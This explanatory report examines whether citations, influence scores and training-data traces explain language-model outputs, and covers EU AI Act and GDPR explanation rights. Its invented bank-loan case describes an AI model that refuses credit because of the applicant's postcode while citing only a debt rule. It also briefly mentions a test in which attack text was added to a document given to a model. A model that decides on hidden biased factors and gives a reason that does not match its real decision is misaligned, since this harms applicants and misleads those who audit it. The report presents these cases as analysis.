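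The study covers one small model and short questions about single facts. The main experiments gave the model only one document, so they concern whether it cites, not how it chooses between sources. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to 6,808 questions with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components clearly affect citation there too, but they explain little of what a model needs to do to cite well.

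### What an influence score explains

A source whose influence on an answer has been measured has a better claim to be an explanation than one that is only linked. In the taxonomy of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, such a measurement counts as feature relevance, the same kind of post-hoc explanation as a score for each word in an email. It has the same weaknesses, including the difficulty of dividing credit between parts that work together, and deserves the same trust.

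An influence score can help explain an output that nothing in the source supports. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to which they had added attack text, and the model refused. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire outside the United Nations. A search for supporting evidence would not have found this sentence, because nothing in the article supports a refusal. The score gave the researchers a likely reason, and they found that the model refused to discuss this topic even without the attack text.

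But the score doesn't show what the model did with the sentence. The model might have recognised a description of suicide, reacted to a single word or treated the whole article as political. All three could produce the same score, but each would need a different correction. A developer could tell them apart by rewriting the sentence in several ways and asking the model again, or by looking inside the network.

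The influence of a source also depends on what surrounds it. In an example from Rorseth and colleagues, a user asks a model to name the best of three tennis players and supplies documents that rank them by different statistics. The model chose Roger Federer, and every combination of documents that led to this answer included the one that ranked players by matches won, which came first in the context. When the researchers moved that document to second place, the model chose Novak Djokovic. "Because of the document about matches won" is a true explanation of the first answer, but anyone who used it to predict the second would have been wrong.

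## Can an output be traced to training data, and does the trace explain it?

A researcher can remove a document from a model's context and repeat the question within seconds, but removing one from the training data requires retraining the whole model without it, which developers of large models can seldom afford. Training data attribution, a form of contributive attribution, therefore estimates which training examples influenced an output.

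### Influence functions

The standard tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to opaque models in 2017. It predicts how a trained model would change if one example had been missing, without any retraining. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how strongly that example pulls on each weight. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves, and so how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. If someone removes a training example $z$, the weights change by about

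$$H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A simple example is a model with a single weight, $\theta$. Fitting it to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with a loss of half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, gives their mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and each number adds 1 to the curvature, so $H$ is 3. For removing the 6, the formula gives a change of −3/3 = −1, which would lower the weight from 3 to 2. Refitting to 1 and 2 actually lowers it to 1.5, a change of −1.5.

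| Number removed | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 |

Every prediction is a third too small because the formula uses the curvature for three numbers, when only two remain after one is removed. The predictions still rank the numbers correctly, which is often all a user needs. With a million numbers, the error would be about one part in a million.

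Explaining an output takes one more step, from the weights to the model's performance on a particular query. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give the general form that most methods approximate. Adding a training example $z_m$ changes the loss on a query $z_q$ by about

$$-\nabla L(z_q)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m)$$

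Suppose the query is the number 1. The loss on it is 2 and the gradient is also 2, so the formula estimates that removing the 6 would lower the loss by −2 × 1/3 × (−3) = 2. The loss actually falls by 1.875, because the new mean of 1.5 is still 0.5 away from the query.

The formula is much harder to apply to large networks. A network with 8 billion weights has 8 billion numbers in each gradient and 64 billion billion entries in its Hessian, which is too many to store. The formula also requires a gradient for every training passage. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and replace the Hessian with a rough substitute. The formula also assumes that the trained weights are the best fit to the data, as the mean is, and that a small change in the data causes a small, smooth change in the weights. A large network may satisfy neither assumption.

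Most developers now train a model in stages, with different data and goals at each stage. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that these shifts can make influence estimates unstable. They cite *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* by Li and colleagues (2024).

### Which passages influence a language model

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar, a version of the method that could search all of a language model's pretraining data. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. TrackStar computes a gradient for each passage, reduces it to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a standard length. A passage scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the model's answer.

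Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages often scored highly because their gradients were large. In a simplified version of TrackStar, the top ten passages included one that stated the fact for 39.3% of facts with scaling, compared with 1.5% without it.

The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared it with BM25, a long-established search method that matches words, and Gecko, which matches meaning. Neither uses the language model being traced. An entailment model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

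| Method | Rank score for the first passage stating the fact | Facts stated in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

For each fact, the rank score is 1 if the first passage states it, 1/2 if the second is the first to do so, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all the facts. Plain word search was best at finding passages that a reader could use to check an answer, while TrackStar was best at finding passages that changed the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

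This measure of influence somewhat favours TrackStar. TrackStar looks for passages whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, and an extra training step on a passage moves the weights along that passage's gradient. The measure also shows the effect of training a finished model on a passage once more, which may differ from what the passage contributed the first time. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on it again may add little. Chang and colleagues chose this measure because they could not retrain the model without each passage. They suspect that early learning helps explain why TrackStar found fewer passages stating the most common facts.

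Some influential passages seem irrelevant to the answer but may help explain how the model guessed it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model lacks information about the person and guesses from associations between names and nationalities. If so, the passage about the professor explains the answer better than a biography of Shumye would, even though it provides no evidence that the answer is correct.

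Other results are noise. When the model correctly placed the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top passage was a blurb for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. A user who sees only the list of passages cannot reliably tell the revealing ones from the useless ones.

The method can also help developers investigate mistakes. For 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, the researchers looked for passages that had influenced the wrong answer. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top passages supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's job as "actor" when the expected answer was "comedian", and he is both. Many more of the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information.

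Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights at different points in training. The larger the model and the more text it had been trained on, the more often the passages that influenced its answers stated the fact. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact outright. If the trend continues, the documents that influenced an answer will more often be ones that can also verify it. But at 8 billion weights, the influential passages still differed widely from the supporting ones, and the study does not show whether that gap closes in the much larger models in use today.

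### Matching the exact words

TrackStar's index of compressed gradients takes up 87 terabytes, and the open model OLMo 2 learned from about 29 times as many tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Their tool looks for training documents that contain the same words as the answer. It covers all the training data of OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which for the largest OLMo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

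1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping the longest version of each and stopping at the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing them at random if there are more.
4. It merges matches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
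5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by how well they match the question and answer together, and colours them by relevance.

To decide which matches are distinctive, the tool multiplies the frequencies of their tokens and ranks the lowest products first. For a phrase of five tokens that each make up 1 in 50 of the training data, the product is about 3 in a billion. For a phrase of three tokens that each make up 1 in 10,000, it is 1 in a trillion, so the tool ranks the shorter phrase higher. The training text is indexed alphabetically, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. This keeps the whole search to about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

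In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds training documents that contain almost the whole sentence. The user can often open the original web page and check the claim in context. But Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it.

A document that matches an output may not support its claim. A page calling it a myth that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair would contain the matching words but contradict the claim. A match also does not establish what caused the output. The same words may appear in thousands of documents, of which the user sees ten, and a paraphrase may have influenced the model just as much but would not match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about software in *Efficient and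 Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, where small edits such as renaming a variable can defeat an exact search. Their tool tolerates such changes, but they caution that finding similar code does not establish that the model memorised it.

OLMoTrace has one clear advantage over a web search run after the model has answered. The model trained on the documents OLMoTrace finds, so they could have affected the answer.

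The matching itself is reliable. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) wrote their own version of the matching tool and ran it on three models, including OLMo 3 32B, which has roughly 6 trillion tokens of training data. In 360 checks with text copied from training documents, the tool found the exact text every time and the original document 357 times. In the other three cases, the text appeared in more documents than the tool displays.

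A greater limitation is that ordinary outputs share little text with the training data. When Barmina and colleagues prompted the models with everyday sentences or sentences close to their training material, the longest match averaged 13–18 tokens. It averaged 25–32 tokens when they gave the models the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did with those openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates. The models had not been trained as chatbots, so the figures for a chatbot could differ.

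Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at where the matches fall within an answer. They asked OLMo 2 32B to reason about moral dilemmas and judge whether an action was permissible, then traced 26,382 of its English responses. About 3.1% of the tokens matched training text. Of those, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Correct and incorrect judgements contained the same share of matching text.

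Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training data and does not simply reproduce memorised judgements. They may well be right, but the percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. The method keeps a limited number of distinctive phrases, so the share of the text that appears somewhere in the training data may be higher than 3.1%. A decision such as "permissible" is also too short and common to produce a distinctive match, even if the model learned it from a very similar dilemma. The 1% shows that the trace provides almost no information about the decision, whatever its origin.

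Some of the matching documents had little to do with the subject. The most frequent matches for the Chinese responses included an article about a restaurant's design and commentary on the video game industry. Farid and colleagues accept that such matches don't show that any document caused a judgement.

### Training a model to name its sources

If a model's weights carry no links to its training documents, a developer can try to add them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted a identifier for each training document into its text. They then trained the model on questions from half of the documents, with the correct identifier after each answer, and tested whether it could cite documents from the other half.

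The experiment used a small model with 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 invented documents, each with facts about several fictitious people. When each document's identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. For those correct answers, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of each document worked poorly, unless the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

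The identifiers contained parts of people's surnames, so the model might have guessed them from the question. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues compared the documents the model suggested for questions about different people with the same surname, and found little overlap. With random eight-digit identifiers, the model still cited the right document first 39.8% of the time.

In this experiment, each fact appears in only one document (apart from reshuffled copies of it), so a document that supports an answer is also the one the model learned it from. In real training data, a fact such as the Moon's diameter appears in many documents, and a model could learn to cite a suitable one that contributed almost nothing to its knowledge. Khalifa and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and have not tested it on real text.

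Mo and colleagues built DebugLM to link outputs to whole datasets instead of single documents. This suits developers, who usually fix a problem by removing or reweighting a dataset. Each training example appears both as an ordinary question and answer and in a second form, with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts the marker before a question, the model returns both an answer and a tag.

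Mo and colleagues applied the method to two existing models with 8 billion weights, using five datasets on subjects such as medical advice and fictitious authors. The tags were correct for about 96% of test questions. However, a separate classifier with only 1 billion weights, trained to recognise the datasets from their text, reached 98%. So a tag can be right because the question resembles a dataset, even if that dataset did not cause the answer.

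On questions that combined two sources, DebugLM scored over 99%, against about 95% for the classifier. Each system had ten attempts, and the test counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them, with no penalty for extra tags. DebugLM also worked when the answer was a single letter, where methods that compare the answer with training text failed. Mo and colleagues see this as proof that the model has learned a true link between knowledge and its origin. But the model still receives the question, which may reveal the dataset just as clearly.

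The study's definition of a correct tag has a more basic problem. The correct tag is the dataset that the test question belongs to, but both models had already been trained on a vast amount of untagged text. One of the five datasets, TruthfulQA, contains questions about common misconceptions that web pages often discuss. A model's answer might come from untagged web text, and the TruthfulQA tag would still count as correct. A stronger test would be to train another copy of the model without the dataset and check whether the behaviour disappears.

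The tags can be useful without passing such a test. Developers can also train the model to refuse any question that belongs to a chosen dataset. In the experiments, the model refused almost all such questions and very few others. This gives developers a quick way to contain a bad dataset. However, the dataset still affects the weights, and the method cannot add tags to a model that has already been trained.

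### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has gone further and built a model that breaks down each output into named concepts. Its February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token to the words of the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Unlike most language models, it fills in masked words, several at a time, within successive blocks of text.

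In an ordinary language model, the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer converts this into a score for every possible token. Before the final layer, Steerling splits the hidden state into three parts: about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and a remainder called the residual. The final layer then adds up their effects on each token's score.

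Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe an earlier version of the design and give the formula for one concept's contribution to the score of a token $y$:

$$C(c_i, y) = w_i\,(v_i \cdot w_y)$$

Here $w_i$ is how active concept $i$ is, from 0 to 1, $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents it, and $w_y$ is the final layer's list for the token. Suppose that Steerling is about to write "risk" in an answer about investing, with these invented figures:

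| Part | Activity | Effect at full activity | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk and danger" | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| "Investing" | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| All unlabelled concepts | | | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

If a developer sets "risk and danger" to zero and changes nothing else, the score for "risk" falls from 5 to 3. LIME would have to estimate this effect from altered copies of the input, but here anyone can calculate it exactly. In this respect, Steerling meets the stricter standard that Gao and colleagues set for intrinsic explanations, because the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.

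The parts always add up exactly because Guide Labs defines the residual as whatever is left of the hidden state after subtracting the concepts. They would add up even if the concepts were meaningless, so it matters more how much the concepts contribute to the output. Guide Labs found that over 84% of the contribution to each token's score came from concepts, and that removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes unlabelled concepts, so the share from concepts with readable names must be smaller.

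The exact part also covers only the last step. It shows how much "risk and danger" added to the score, but not why the concept was active, which depends on the opaque network before it. If Steerling answered the question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the network might identify Texas and then Austin before it activated any concept. The list could then show a concept such as "US cities" but none of the reasoning. Guide Labs accepts this limit in its June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which does not claim that people can understand every part of the model.

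### Whether the labels fit

A concept's contribution can be calculated exactly even when its name is misleading. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The formula would correctly predict what happens when someone turns the concept down, but a person reading "sports" would not learn that gender had affected the output. Researchers call this concept leakage. Training encourages it because extra information in a concept can help the model predict the next word.

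The labels came from other AI systems. One language model tagged 44 million short pieces of text, and software grouped the tags into concepts. A second model then labelled all the training data, about 11 billion pieces. During training, Steerling had to predict each piece's missing words and its labels. This might teach a model to display the right labels while it makes its decisions in some other way. The design partly addresses that concern, since the concepts do feed into the output. It doesn't rule out leakage, in which a concept affects the output for reasons not covered by its name.

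Guide Labs tries to prevent leakage during training. It sometimes replaces the model's own concept activity with the true labels, which cannot carry hidden information, and it penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concepts. The finished model scores 96.2% at detecting labelled concepts in new text, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. This shows that the "sports" concept becomes active when a text is about sport, but the concept could still carry information about gender.

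The company also ran a small study in which eight annotators saw lists of words typical of texts with a given label and rated how well different names fitted them, from 1 to 5. Guide Labs' labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of related but different concepts 2.72 or less. The labels are therefore good names for groups of texts. But the study could not detect leakage, because the words came from the labelled texts and not from Steerling's own concepts.

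A direct test would change something the label should ignore. A researcher could take pairs of sports reports that differ only in whether the athlete is a man or a woman, measure whether the activity of "sports" changes, and, if it does, check whether that change alters the output. The results above all come from Guide Labs, so a test like this would be more persuasive if researchers outside the company ran it.

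### How Steerling finds training documents

Steerling estimates which training data influenced an output by searching for training text that resembles it, instead of using influence functions, which Guide Labs considered impractical at this scale. The February announcement describes the training data that "drove the output", but the more careful June report calls the method a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

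It does this by comparing embeddings, lists of 1,024 numbers that represent the meaning of each piece of text. The index holds about 11 billion embeddings in 808 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth of the space that TrackStar needs for a much smaller collection. The search is approximate to save space and time. When Guide Labs tested it with 1,000 pieces of training text, the same piece appeared among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. That is a good result for a search engine, but the test did not measure whether the retrieved text influenced the model's output.

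In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling recommends spreading the risk. The search returns passages on the right subject, about market timing and taking reasonable risks, and a reader could follow them to their sources. But thousands of other passages about investing might have shaped the advice just as much, and the search does not test what Steerling would have written without any of them.

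The June report argues that the results are still meaningful because similarity is measured by the same network that makes Steerling's predictions. But elsewhere it describes an index built from the embeddings of the separate model that labelled the training data. If the search uses that separate model to measure similarity, it would return the same passages for a given sentence no matter which language model generated it.

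## Do laws and standards ask for an explanation or a trace?

A list of similar training passages may be enough for a curious user, but a regulator or someone denied a bank loan may have a legal right to something more specific. Laws and standards usually distinguish explaining a system from keeping records of what it did, although some group both under transparency.

### Two duties, sometimes under one heading

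According to Informa Connect's summary, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) from the European Commission's expert group on AI divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions, including how its developers collected and labelled the data. Explainability means people can understand the system's technical processes and the human decisions around them. Communication includes telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

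According to the expert group, traceability makes a system easier to audit and to explain, which implies that it is not itself an explanation. The group also accepted that people can't always explain why an opaque model produced a particular output. In such cases it recommended other measures, including traceability, audits and clear information about what the system can do. The guidelines therefore give some official support to companies that offer sources when they can't explain a model, but they don't support calling those sources an explanation.

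The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, now put traceability and explanation under separate principles. The accountability principle calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that others can analyse a system's outputs. The transparency and explainability principle calls for plain information, where feasible and useful, about the data sources, factors, processes or logic that led to an output. It comes close to accepting a source as an explanation, because it lists data sources alongside logic. But it covers only sources that led to the output, so a page that software found after the model had answered would not qualify.

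NIST, the US standards agency, is more precise about what makes an explanation good. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips and colleagues proposed that a system should

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- make its explanations meaningful, so that the intended audience can understand them;
- make its explanations accurate, so that they correctly reflect why it produced an output or how it works;
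- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A link beside the Moon's diameter meets the first principle because it is evidence for the output, and the second if the reader can understand the page. It meets the third only if the page contributed to the output in the way the link implies. The second and third principles correspond closely to Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

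NIST also separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of an answer. If a chatbot copies a misprint and correctly reports that it did so, its explanation is accurate even though its answer is wrong. An explanation's accuracy can conflict with how meaningful it is, since a complete account of a network's calculations would be accurate but meaningless to almost everyone.

NIST's principles and its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) are both voluntary. The framework associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision. A log can record what happened without explaining how or why the system made its decision.

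### What traceability demands of a system

Traceability can require far more than a link to a source. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll reviewed AI principles and policy documents from around the world and worked out what they would require of software. Kroll defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines it as an investigator's ability to reconstruct what produced a system's behaviour at a given time and connect the outcome to design choices, data use and the people responsible.

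If a bank used an AI assistant to decide on loans, these records would cover which version of the lending policy the assistant searched, who approved that version, who chose the model, and what tests the model had passed. A citation to the policy would show at most which version the assistant searched.

Technical standards define traceability in several ways. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it as how far one can establish relationships between items such as requirements and system elements. A related technical report defines it as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". One of NIST's security controls is instead about tracing an action to whoever it was taken for. The paper argues that these definitions already move towards justification, but that the records include no assessment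 of whether the justification is good. For example, a record may show that a manager approved a change to the bank's assistant without showing that the manager had a good reason.

Traceability in Kroll's broad sense can therefore explain why the bank's assistant searches the lending policy at all and who decided that it should, but not what the network does with the policy.

### The AI Act, provision by provision

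The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or models, and on deployers, which use the systems in their work. It is strictest about "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for these systems. Four provisions matter most here.

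| Provision | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 13 | Deployers get the information they need to interpret a high-risk system's output | The same dates as Article 12 |
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content | 2 August 2025, with until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
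| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, though possibly without effect until December 2027 |

Records alone can satisfy Article 12, which requires logs that ensure "a level of traceability" suited to the system's purpose. The logs must record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition cameras, they must also include at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these logs to establish that the system matched a camera image to an entry in a police database, but not why it did.

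Article 13 goes beyond records by requiring a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, presents this requirement as a response to opacity and adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Under the article itself, however, the provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A provider could argue that it has nothing to describe if its system lacks that ability, but it would still have to make the output interpretable.

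Sources could help with part of this duty. If an assistant recommends refusing a loan and shows the relevant paragraph of the bank's policy, a loan officer can check the recommendation against it. But the instructions must also include information such as the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and links in an answer won't provide that. The duty is also owed to the bank, not the loan applicant.

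The training summary under Article 53 describes a whole model, not any single output. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains scraped for training. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission says the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and that it left out some detail to protect trade secrets.

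The article doesn't require providers to trace individual outputs to training data. The summary could list an astronomy site that had no influence on a model's answer about the Moon, or omit one that did. Providers that fail to publish a summary can still be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A log could help the deployer prepare this explanation, and a cited rule might be one of the main elements of the decision,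 but neither would show what part the AI system played.

It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right against it before December 2027. The opposite argument is that legislators postponed specific parts of the Act and did not include Article 86.

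Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already provides this right.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

Under the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of this phrase was disputed for years, and the most important ruling on it is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

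A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that CK was not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

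In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. Another court, responsible for enforcing that ruling, appointed an expert to list what the company should disclose. The expert said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

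The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court also ruled that complexity did not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

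The explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. A formula with dozens of terms could be completely accurate and still leave CK unable to tell which fact to challenge. A clear account wouldn't help either if it described a different process, as the one about equal weighting may have done. The Court therefore requires the explanation to be both meaningful to the person and accurate about the system, two qualities that NIST separates.

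It also suggested that, to explain profiling like CK's, a court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell someone that they would have passed with two fewer missed payments. Working this out resembles the experiments in which researchers alter an input and rerun the model, and it requires no access to the network's internals. Companies that use opaque models can therefore meet the standard in principle, but they have to test the system and not just prompt it for an explanation.

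The formula still matters under the ruling. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that material to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. An authority that receives the formula could also use it to check whether the short explanation is true.

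It is still open whether the same standard applies to the AI Act. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that it does. BEUC wants an explanation under Article 86 to include the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the outcome, and has called for official guidelines confirming this. It argues partly that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR. This is not quite right, because the GDPR refers to information about the "logic involved", whereas Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's argument from purpose is stronger. Both rights exist so that people can recognise and act on a mistake or a violation, and a vague explanation would not let them do that.

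### When a lender's assistant cites the bank's policy

Suppose a bank's AI assistant refuses someone a loan. It writes that the applicant's debt payments are too high for their income and links to a paragraph of the bank's lending policy that sets a limit of 40%. The applicant earns €2,500 a month and pays €900 a month towards debts.

The applicant can use the citation to confirm that the rule exists and that the assistant described it correctly. They can also work out that €900 is only 36% of their income, so the rule should not have led to a refusal. Without the citation, they might not have known that there was anything to dispute.

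The applicant can't tell from the policy which figures the assistant used, because the policy contains nothing about them. But the GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them. The applicant uses this right and finds that the bank's file still includes a loan they have repaid, which raises their payments to €1,100, or 44% of their income. The citation was correct for the file as it stood, and the applicant can ask the bank to correct the file.

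They could still ask whether the debt limit was the only reason for the refusal. To find out, the bank runs the application again with different details. Because the model's answers vary, it runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Debt payments in the file | Postcode | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| €1,100 (44% of income) | The applicant's | 20 |
| €900 (36% of income) | The applicant's | 19 |
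| €1,100 (44% of income) | Another area | 20 |
| €900 (36% of income) | Another area | 1 |

Even with the debts corrected, the assistant still refuses almost every time. The postcode matters too, perhaps because the model learned in training to associate the area with risk. Reading the policy would not reveal this. If the bank had changed only one detail at a time, it would have found almost no effect from either and might have concluded that neither mattered. Similarly, removing one of two identical passages from a model's context can make both look irrelevant.

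"Your debts exceed our limit" was therefore a good reason for refusing the application as filed, and the source supported it, but it did not adequately explain how the assistant treated the applicant. The applicant would have corrected the debt figure, applied again and probably been refused again. To meet the Court's standard, an explanation would have to mention the postcode, because the applicant could not effectively contest the decision without knowing about its role.

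Which law the applicant can use depends on who made the decision. If the assistant decided alone, the GDPR right already applies. It may also apply if a loan officer signed the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If the officer treated the assistant's output as only one consideration among several, the applicant may need Article 86 of the AI Act, whose starting date is uncertain. The Act also doesn't cover high-risk systems that were on the market before its main high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have separate deadlines.

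The applicant might also ask why the bank set the limit at 40%. People at the bank chose that figure, so the answer would have to come from records of who set it and on what grounds, not from any explanation of the model. This is the kind of traceability Kroll describes.

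## Does source attribution count as transparency?

Lawmakers mostly distinguish explanations from records, but companies that build and sell AI systems use the words more loosely. "Transparency" alone has several meanings. AWS's *Considerations for addressing the core dimensions of responsible AI for Amazon Bedrock* (2024), a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, defines it as understanding how AI systems make decisions, why they produce specific results and what data they use. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) defines it as enabling people to make informed choices about their engagement with a system. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the American law firm Debevoise uses the word to mean telling people that they are dealing with AI.

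A link beside an answer helps people make informed choices, but it doesn't show them that a machine wrote the answer. It supplies at most the data, the last of the three things in AWS's 2024 definition.

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out another ambiguity, which is that "transparent" can describe either an AI system itself or what people are in a position to know about it. A company can therefore be right that links to sources leave its customers better informed, while a critic is right that the model is as opaque as before.

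### The claim that explainability is traceability

Craig's *Pop Quiz*, an independent exam-preparation post for developers who build on AWS, makes this claim most bluntly. In its scenario, a regulator asks how a RAG assistant arrived at an answer, and a product manager has promised a score for each input, like those a credit-scoring model reports. Craig says the team should instead deliver the citations, along with documentation of how the model behaves, because explainability for such a model "is traceability". Craig argues that such scores suit a small, stable set of inputs and not free text. The raw prompt and answer aren't enough either, because they show what happened but not what supported it.

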